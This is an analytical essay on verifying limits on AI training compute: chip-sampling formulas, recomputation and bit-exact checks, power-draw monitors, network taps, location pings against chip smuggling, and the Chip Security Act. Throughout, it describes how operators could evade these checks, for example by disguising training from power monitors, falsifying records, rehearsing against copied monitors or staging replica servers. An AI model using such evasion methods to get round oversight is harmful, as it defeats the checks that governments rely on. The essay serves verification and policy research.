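An IAEA inspector can calculate how many cans of plutonium to measure because a bomb needs a known amount of material. Training a large AI model also takes a minimum amount of computing, usually spread over many chips for weeks. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used this to calculate how many chips inspectors would have to examine to find evidence of a forbidden run. (Chinchilla is a language model that the company DeepMind trained in 2022.)

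### Random snapshots of a chip's memory

Training gradually adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so each chip in the run holds a share of them. In Shavit's scheme, firmware on every chip occasionally pauses the work, copies the weights from the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The chip keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the owner can keep them secret.

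The snapshots follow a memoryless schedule. If they came at set times, the owner could swap fake weights into the memory just beforehand.

Inspectors later choose chips at random from a register of owners. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner that doesn't want inspectors in its building could send the chips to a neutral site. For each hash, the owner must produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training behind them, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during the run. The verifier reruns parts of the transcript to check whether it produces those weights. If it does, the verifier can tell from the transcript how large the run was.

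Shavit includes physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its attestation. Most of these attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so an owner who disabled the snapshots would still risk being caught.

Parts of the scheme still need to be invented. Researchers have fooled early methods of checking transcripts, and Shavit knew of none that provably resists forgery. The firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves that problem.

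### How many chips to inspect

To catch a run with probability p, the verifier has to inspect at least s chips in every monitoring period, where

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m/T

and

- H is the size of the run in operations;
- a is the number of operations that one chip performs in a day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- C is the number of chips that the owner has;
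- f is the average number of snapshots that each chip takes in a day;
- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also the longest that a finished run should go undetected.

This is the formula for repeated checks, 1 − (1 − d)^n, solved for n, the number of checks. The run needs H/(aT) chips, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in it is H/(aTC). The chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). The product of these two chances is d, the per-check sensitivity. The factor T_m/T spreads the inspections over all the periods in the run.

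Shavit projects that training a Chinchilla model with 280 billion weights would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the run would occupy about 3,800 H100s for 30 days, or 3.8% of a fleet of 100,000 chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, each chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from it, so d is about 3.6%. The verifier then needs to inspect 62 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the run.

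Shavit's table gives the number of inspections a year for runs of different sizes, using the same snapshot rate, 30-day period and 90% target:

| Run to catch | Operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
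| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The table follows a simpler version of the formula, which is accurate when the run uses a small part of the fleet:

inspections a year ≈ 365 × ln(1/(1 − p)) × (aC/H) / (1 − e^(−f·T_m)).

(The run in the last row would take up about half of a 100,000-chip fleet, and there the full formula gives 45 inspections instead of 60.)

The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the size of the fleet, because a run of a given size is harder to find among more chips. It also doubles when the run is half as large. A 25% chance of detection, the deterrence threshold in the earlier example with a $300 million penalty, takes only an eighth as many inspections as a 90% chance.

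Catching runs sooner requires more inspections or more frequent snapshots. If the monitoring period falls from 30 days to one, the chance that a chip took a snapshot during the period drops from 95% to 9.5%, so the verifier needs ten times as many inspections. It could avoid this by having each chip take three snapshots a day instead of one every ten days. But chips in a training run work in step, so pausing one for a snapshot may hold up all the others. In the run with 3,800 chips, the pauses would come about every eight seconds instead of every four minutes.

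The formula covers only runs of at least twice the limit. If a rule forbids runs larger than H, a snapshot taken before the run reaches H doesn't prove a violation, since the owner might have been about to stop. The verifier therefore needs a snapshot from the second half of a run of 2H. Shavit suggests using a smaller H in the formula to close this gap. In Gloria Z's example, 100 chips out of 10,000 reach a treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 116 days. The formula gives 62 inspections every 30 days to catch a run that continues to twice the limit. To catch a run that stops at the limit, the verifier would set H to half the limit and make about 125 inspections every 30 days.

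Several companies could also each lend a few chips to a shared run, perhaps on a government's orders. The verifier would then have to treat all their chips as one fleet. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, among 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

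### Smaller runs and faster chips

Shavit's expectation that the most worrying training runs would be among the largest, and would therefore remain easy to find, looks weaker now. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, and sees it as bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power.

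A limit that once looked strict can therefore miss important models. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites an American executive order that temporarily required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below that line. The strongest ones may still have exceeded it, so a high limit may catch the most advanced models and miss those just behind them.

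Lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 operations requires ten times as many inspections. Faster chips also increase the number of inspections, because a run of the same size needs fewer chips. If chips become three times as fast and the fleet stays the same size, the number of inspections triples.

### Recomputing parts of a record

Rerunning a random part of a computation can test any declared work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on new data). These customers can't see what the company's computers are doing and may suspect it of doing less than they paid for.

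AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps of training. As the work proceeds, the company sends the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block, which commits the company to those numbers. The customer later picks blocks at random. A sealed part of a processor recomputes those blocks from the stored data and compares the results.

If k out of N blocks are false and the customer checks n of them, the chance of missing every false one is

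(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × …

with n factors. Suppose the record has 1,000 blocks, the company has falsified 100, and the customer checks ten. The chance of detection is then about 65%, even though the customer has checked only 1% of the record. If the company has falsified only ten blocks, it falls to about 10%, and with a single false block it is 1%. Jin and colleagues conclude that a cheat does best by falsifying as few blocks as possible.

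How much of the record an owner would have to falsify depends on the violation. Passing off a long forbidden training run as permitted work would probably mean falsifying a large part of the record, which makes it easier for the verifier to detect by sampling. Changing a model's behaviour with a small amount of poisoned data might require falsifying very little.

The checks are feasible, but they slow training and require a lot of storage. Recording slowed the fine-tuning of a model with 14 billion weights by 11% to 28%, depending on the size of the blocks, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. The version with the lowest overhead stored 179 gigabytes for about two minutes of training. At that rate, a day of training would produce about 120 terabytes of records.

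Jin and colleagues recommend that a customer wait until the company has committed to the whole record before checking any of it, because early checks may show the company where the customer tends to look. But if a verifier waited until the end of a forbidden training run, the owner would already have the model. It seems better to have the owner commit to its records every day and to draw each day's sample uniformly at random, so that the owner can't use past checks to predict the next ones.

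Recomputation cannot find work that the owner left out of the record, such as the hidden 1% in Gloria Z's example.

### Rounding errors as an excuse

When a recomputed result differs slightly from the recorded one, the owner can blame rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and AI chips split long sums in ways that depend on the hardware and software. AFTUNE therefore accepts small differences. Jin and colleagues found that with the low-precision numbers many AI systems use, the necessary tolerance was too wide for meaningful checks of inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests.

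Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this apparent randomness in inference isn't random. Two widely used programs for running language models gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip;
- the model's exact weights;
- the way the work was split between chips;
- the software versions;
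- the number of requests processed together.

The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the calculations of four types of Nvidia chip bit for bit, so a verifier would not need the same hardware as the owner.

An owner that recorded these five facts could no longer explain a mismatch as rounding, so each check would either pass or fail. If 0.1% of records were false, checking 3,200 answers at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, since 1 − 0.999^3,200 is about 0.96. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could do this work, however many answers the owner produces.

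That last point differs from Shavit's result, that more chips require more inspections, because Cankaya assumes a cheat who falsifies a fixed percentage of the records, while Shavit assumes one who needs a fixed amount of computing. A forbidden run of a given size takes up a smaller percentage of a larger site's work, so a verifier has to check more records there to find it.

Cankaya tested only inference. Some training software uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although exact alternatives exist and some leading developers already prefer them. For now, exact checks would be most useful for confirming that chips declared as serving customers produced the recorded answers.

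### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

A verifier could record what enters and leaves a site without relying on the owner's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a network tap on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the original data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a sealed facility, which can rerun the work and check whether it accounts for the traffic.

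The owner might fear that the tap is leaking secrets, so a glass splitter gives the owner an identical copy of everything the verifier receives. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not measured a detection rate.

The tap is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of hidden work. It doesn't directly detect the work, and guards would still have to stop people from installing another cable or carrying out a disk. But if it succeeded, it could lower the detection probability needed for deterrence. An owner who can't get the finished model out of the building may still lose it when inspectors arrive, so the threshold would be closer to G/(G + F) than to G/F. This is an inference from the design, and the effect would be small for an owner who could profit from the model inside the same building.

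### Power meters

Every computation uses electricity, and a verifier can install its own meter outside the chips. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computing a verifier could not rule out even with a perfect record of power use. Using measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips, they found a worst case of 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The energy an operation takes depends on how the chip carries it out, so the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of work.

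With the strictest added checks, including rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the share of capacity an owner could hide fell to 5.9%. That is still too high to detect the run in Gloria Z's example, which uses only 1% of the site's capacity. An owner who could hide 5.9% of 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days.

The pattern of power use reveals more than the total. In a large training run, the chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. The program was tested on simulated power records divided into five-minute windows. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements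 from a probe on the supply cable of one H200 chip. Its monitor learned what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else.

| Test | Conditions | Forbidden training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rhythm, no disguise | Simulated, five minutes | at least 96% | 1% of windows |
| Power rhythm, strongest disguise | Simulated, five minutes | 27% | 1% of windows |
| Power rhythm, strongest disguise | Simulated, 24 hours | 87% | about 0.1% of runs |
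| Supply current, with and without disguise | One H200, five seconds | at least 99.9% | 0.6% of windows when answering requests, 0.1% when idle |

An owner can partly disguise training, as the second row shows, but even weak evidence adds up over a day. Each window gets a score p, the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious. The program turns p into a multiplier, 1/(2√p), and keeps a running product of the multipliers. A typical honest window, with p at 50%, multiplies the product by 0.7. A window more suspicious than 99% of honest ones multiplies it by five. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, and five such windows in a row would be enough to set it off. If the windows are independent, an honest site has at most a one in 1,000 chance of setting off the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

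In the simulation, the alarm caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. This is much slower than the formula for repeated checks would suggest. If each window had an independent 27% chance of revealing the training, the chance of at least one detection within an hour would be 98%. Detection took longer partly because the program needs more than one suspicious window, to avoid accusing honest sites, and partly because the disguise worked much better for some runs than for others. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for a month would probably not have caught them. This is another shared failure, and the verifier would need a different kind of check to find those runs.

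Disguise also makes training less efficient. In small tests, the disguises that worked best required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. If the smaller figure held for a large run, a run that would have taken 116 days would take 224, leaving more time for other checks to detect it. But the figure could be different for a frontier model, which is far larger than any model in those tests, where the largest had 30 million weights.

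The simulation depends on assumptions about how a data centre's power draw varies, particularly when it is serving customers. The H200 measurements are real, but they cover one chip and one small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor. In those conditions, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It raised none while the chip was answering requests, but that period was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

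Kimpson also found that the monitor could fail without any visible sign. When its training recordings of permitted work were incomplete, it sometimes raised constant alarms, which a verifier would notice. In other cases, including when the operator had trained a model during the recordings, it missed hidden training and raised no alarms. Verifiers would therefore need to supervise the recordings and occasionally run forbidden work themselves to check that the alarm goes off. Otherwise, a few months without alarms would be little evidence of compliance.

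### Evidence with an innocent explanation

Designers of these systems often assume a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to keep looking compliant. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that this gives the defender a large advantage, because a covert attacker "is caught if they fail to stay hidden even once", while an open attacker can keep trying after a failure. A verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

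Cankaya objects that a mismatch may come not only from cheating but also from a stray particle that flips a bit in memory or a fault in the verifier's own software. If owners can blame malfunctions, one detected mismatch will not deter them much. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

Some evidence of cheating is much harder to explain away. In Cankaya's system, an owner who can't supply data matching a hash has failed the check. A recomputation that gives the wrong answer is more ambiguous, because a false declaration or a technical fault could cause it. A power alarm is weaker evidence still. Large batches of ordinary requests can produce the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for, and the H200 monitor reacts to any undeclared work, whether or not it involves AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under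 nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have a legitimate explanation.

Forbidden runs are presumably rare, so even with a low false-alarm rate, an alarm can be more likely false than true. Suppose one site in 100 is hiding a training run with the strongest disguise. If a single five-minute window looks suspicious, there is a 21% chance that the site is cheating. An alarm from the day-long test raises that chance to about 90%. But if 2% of honest sites run batches of requests that set off the same alarm, the chance falls to about 30%, and watching for longer doesn't help, because those sites keep producing the same pattern.

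The other governments in a treaty might therefore want several findings before they act. Suppose a schedule gives a 90% chance of at least one finding against a forbidden run, while an honest operator produces an average of 0.1 unexplained findings over the same period. If findings occur independently, requiring more of them has these effects:

| Findings needed before anyone acts | Chance of acting against a forbidden run | Chance of acting against an honest operator | Checks needed to restore 90% |
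|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 9.5% | no change |
| Two | 67% | 0.5% | 1.7 times as many |
| Three | 40% | 0.02% | 2.3 times as many |

On these numbers, catching a covert adversary once is not enough, but requiring three findings is practical. With 2.3 times as many checks, the verifier would still catch 90% of forbidden runs, and the risk of wrongly accusing an honest operator would be about 0.2%. The findings need separate causes, because three mismatches from the same software bug are no better than one. The verifier would therefore be wise to require different kinds of evidence, such as a failed recomputation and a power alarm at the same site.

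A careful adversary can also reduce its risk by practising. Cankaya points out that a government could build a copy of the monitoring system, test ways of cheating in secret, and use only those that worked reliably. Deterrence therefore depends on the probability of detecting the best method it has found, which may be far below the average in published tests. The verifier could make the copy less accurate by keeping some checks secret. It could also keep the committed hashes, require owners to keep the data behind them, and re-examine both years later with better software, so that a cheat would have to defeat tests that did not exist when it practised. But by then the owner would have had the model for years, so the penalty for a late discovery would have to exceed the whole gain from cheating.

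The two sides can avoid much of the ambiguity by agreeing beforehand on how to handle it. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn which faults occur in normal use, and agreeing on steps that give investigators increasing access until they can decide between error and malice. For example, one failed recomputation might require the owner to repeat the work in front of both sides, and a second might let inspectors remove the chips for examination. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. An agreement could go further and make refusal itself a violation, with its own penalty, so that an owner could not escape punishment by keeping the evidence ambiguous.

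## Location checks on exported chips and the Chip Security Act

Inspectors can sample the chips in a registered data centre only if the chips are still there. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to those countries anyway. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the restrictions, mainly needs to know where a chip is, which is easier to check than what it is computing.

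Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. This unit counts chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of these sales can go to a front company. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars.

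### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

The cheapest way to check a chip's location is to time its answer to a message, or ping. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce, and the chip returns it signed. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, so the realistic limit is closer to 100 km.

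Suppose a buyer declares that its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a chip replies to a ping from a landmark server in Singapore in five milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. A slower reply of 30 milliseconds wouldn't prove that the chip had been moved, because it could come from China or from a nearby chip on a slow network.

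*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found this method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. Satellite signals also have trouble penetrating data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use private fibre and fast connections to make a distant chip seem closer. This would work if the verifier judged distance by typical internet delays, which are much longer than the time light needs to cover the same distance. A limit based on the speed of light would prevent this trick but rule out fewer places.

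Stolen keys are a worse problem, because a computer in Malaysia that held the keys of a thousand smuggled chips could reply on time for all of them. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by its physical differences from other chips instead of by a stored key. In small-scale tests, their method recognised up to 100% of the chips it had seen before. An attacker who took over a landmark server could also falsify the response times.

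### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a location ping only when it has power and a network connection. It has neither during shipping, so pings can't detect a diversion between the factory and the data centre. If the verifier accepts missing replies, a smuggler doesn't need to fake a reply.

The verifier therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year because of faults. At that rate, an honest owner of 2,400 chips would lose about 11 a year. Network outages and maintenance would temporarily stop more chips from responding, but if 500 chips at a site didn't respond for a month, the owner would need to explain why. BIS could also set a deadline for new chips to respond for the first time, so that a buyer could not claim for a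 year that they were still in storage.

American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A smuggler who knows about this has to search every shipment, including the many with no tracker.

Weekly pings on a published timetable would probably work about as well as random ones, because a smuggler would have to carry a chip across a border and reinstall it before each ping, whereas a hidden training run can pause for an hour. Unpredictable timing matters much more when people do the checking.

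### Visits, cameras and requests to return a chip

Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. These are the main ones for checking location:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High, so best kept for risky exports |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Lower than visits |
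| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than visits |
| Random request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies |
| Timed pings | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers |

A high rating means that state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind fronts and professional brokers would all find the method difficult to evade. The ratings are judgements rather than test results, and the one for pings seems generous given the evasions that Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe.

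The video methods get a lower rating mainly because AI can generate a convincing picture of a data centre in real time. An auditor can make the video harder to fake by asking for something unexpected during the call, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code the auditor has just read out.

Return requests would have owners send chips to inspectors instead of having inspectors visit. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a register and tell each owner to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

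Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so a few requests should cause little disruption. A site with 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year. If BIS also requested nine a year, and every missing chip counted as a detection, the formula for repeated checks gives these results:

| Share of the site's chips diverted | Chance that at least one request names a missing chip |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
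| 50% | 99.8% |

Return requests would therefore work very well against a front company that sells nearly everything it buys, but poorly against an employee who steals a few chips from a large site.

The deadline may be less strict than it appears, because a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours. A smuggler with help at customs might retrieve a single chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong country but would not stop someone from carrying it back by hand first.

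### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the American server manufacturer Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the men conspired to smuggle chips to China and deceived inspectors with replicas. The real equipment had allegedly already left, and non-working servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers had taken its place. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

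If the allegations are true, more visits of the same kind would have achieved little, because an inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers would probably miss a good replica every time. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, examining labels for tampering and comparing the names of the company's representatives with a list submitted beforehand. They also mention a stronger test, which is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with its secret key. Inspectors could do this for a random sample, and embassy staff could do it for returned chips.

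A surprise visit would have made the staging harder too, since replicas take time to build and install. But a smuggler who expected a visit at some point could leave the replicas in place permanently. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would expose them even if the date of the visit were public.

### Pings compared with inspections

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most detailed comparison, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. CSET recommends a centralised ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. It judges the cost feasible but not trivial, and expects the system to help BIS find smugglers and raise their costs. CSET also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings, which it thinks the debate has largely overlooked.

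In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors. The team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Mailing a chip to an inspector failed on security, which conflicts with Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for return requests. Testing each returned chip's key might resolve some of the disagreement, because a replica would fail, but a chip flown back from China would still pass.

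The team also simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is strong evidence about finding chips, but it doesn't show how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise said the added costs could deter some smugglers, but called the amount "unknowable".

CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That knowledge now tends to get lost. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server manufacturers are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts, but nobody has to track a chip through every resale. CSET would have an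 independent organisation certified by BIS run the ping servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these proposals into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, Chow (2026) reported on the move to include three measures on exports to China, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

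By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Negotiators still had to agree on a final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about diverted chips the same day, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, found important questions still unanswered. On 5 December the Act was still under negotiation.

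Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a version for the defence bill in late June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips exported from the United States or moved within or between foreign countries. Any of these could qualify:

- "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination;
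- periodic attestations by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed pings through a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The attestations in the second option are statements by a company and are not signed by the chip. To use this option, an American company must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, so it would suit a cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. Super Micro would not have qualified to use it for its servers, because it sells them to others. The indictment still gives reason to be cautious about relying on a company's statements, since it accuses senior staff of taking part in the smuggling.

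The text doesn't set a minimum number of audits, pings or attestations, so an audit every five years would count as periodic. However, the Secretary could vary the requirements by region and company according to the risk of diversion, which would allow frequent checks on new resellers and few on established cloud companies.

### Whether periodic checks can be random

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the word "periodic" does not require checks to be unannounced. Companies that know the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but evidence from air monitoring and fish markets supports the point. Nuclear inspectors combine scheduled and unannounced visits for the same reason.

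The wording doesn't seem to rule out random visits either, since an auditor who comes about twice a year on unpredictable dates is still auditing periodically in the ordinary sense. The Commerce Department could therefore fix the problem in its regulations by requiring a minimum average rate, secret dates and a test that replicas can't pass. It could also accept annual visits by appointment, which would be easier.

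Rehman also criticises the Act's deadlines. The May 2025 version would have required the first mechanisms after 180 days, while the later version allows a year. Improved mechanisms might take about four years. Rehman suspects that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, pressed for the delays.

A change to the reporting duty could matter more. The March version that Rehman quotes requires a rule under which companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under Huizenga's June amendment, the rule "may include" this duty. If the Secretary left it out, a company might see thousands of pings go unanswered without having to tell anyone. BIS could ask for the information, but it would need to know when to ask. The amendment also allows, but doesn't require, BIS to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Random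 return requests would depend on such a record.

### The chipmakers' objections

Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A hidden way to control a chip could let criminals or a hostile government disable a customer's data centre, and foreign customers might buy from someone else if they thought Washington had that control.

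The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches, which slightly overstates it. Under Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (software that disables a chip outside an approved area). The Act would therefore neither require nor ban kill switches, and another clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged. In any case, a chip can send a signed reply to a ping without having a kill switch.

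Critics also doubt that tracking would work in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal doesn't match the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Offline data centres, for example, cannot answer pings. The CAIS Action Fund points to the audit option for these sites. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose the most suitable method, although the June text leaves the final choice to the Secretary.

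Nvidia's own work is evidence that pings are technically possible. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company is developing software that uses communication delays to locate chips, and that its Blackwell chips are due to get it first. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who backs the Act, that the Act's tracking requirements were technically doable. The remaining disagreement is over reliability, cost and customers' trust.

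The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) estimated that the House bill would require about $12 million in spending over its first several years, and that its cost to private companies would stay below the level at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. Huizenga's amendment would let the Secretary waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

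Chipmakers could also benefit from the checks. The first version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested that better ways of detecting smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. An owner that expected easier access to future chips would also have more to lose by cheating.

### What a smuggler stands to gain and lose

Estimating a rough deterrence threshold for smuggling requires the smuggler's gain and the penalty. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) describes a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. The legal price is about $25,000 per chip, according to figures from rebuilding.tech, so the chips alone would have cost about $60 million.

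The $60 million difference is an upper limit on the profit, because the smuggler also has to pay for the rest of each server, transport and middlemen. Mark-ups probably also vary a good deal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, or less than $37,500 each, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

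Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to roughly $300,000 before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison, and the court can confiscate the proceeds. Huizenga's amendment would apply the same law to breaches of the Chip Security Act.

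For a $120 million sale, the maximum civil penalty would be $240 million. If the smuggler has already hidden the profit when caught, the threshold is G/F:

| Penalty that BIS can collect | Profit of $12 million | Profit of $30 million | Profit of $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 million | 5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| $50 million | 24% | 60% | none |
| $10 million | none | none | none |

The first row might describe a large server manufacturer, which would also risk losing its right to export. The last row might describe a front company with few assets, which fines alone would not deter. BIS can fine foreign firms, but American prosecutors need an arrest and usually an extradition to imprison a foreign broker. Exporters could make the penalty more certain by taking a large deposit from new buyers and returning it after a few years of successful checks.

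Prison changes the calculation for employees within reach of American courts. If someone expects to make $5 million from a scheme that the authorities can't recover, and would give up $20 million to avoid the likely sentence, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. Nobody can measure the $20 million figure well, but an executive with a good salary and a family would probably give up more to avoid prison than a broker who can't be extradited.

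### The chance of being punished today

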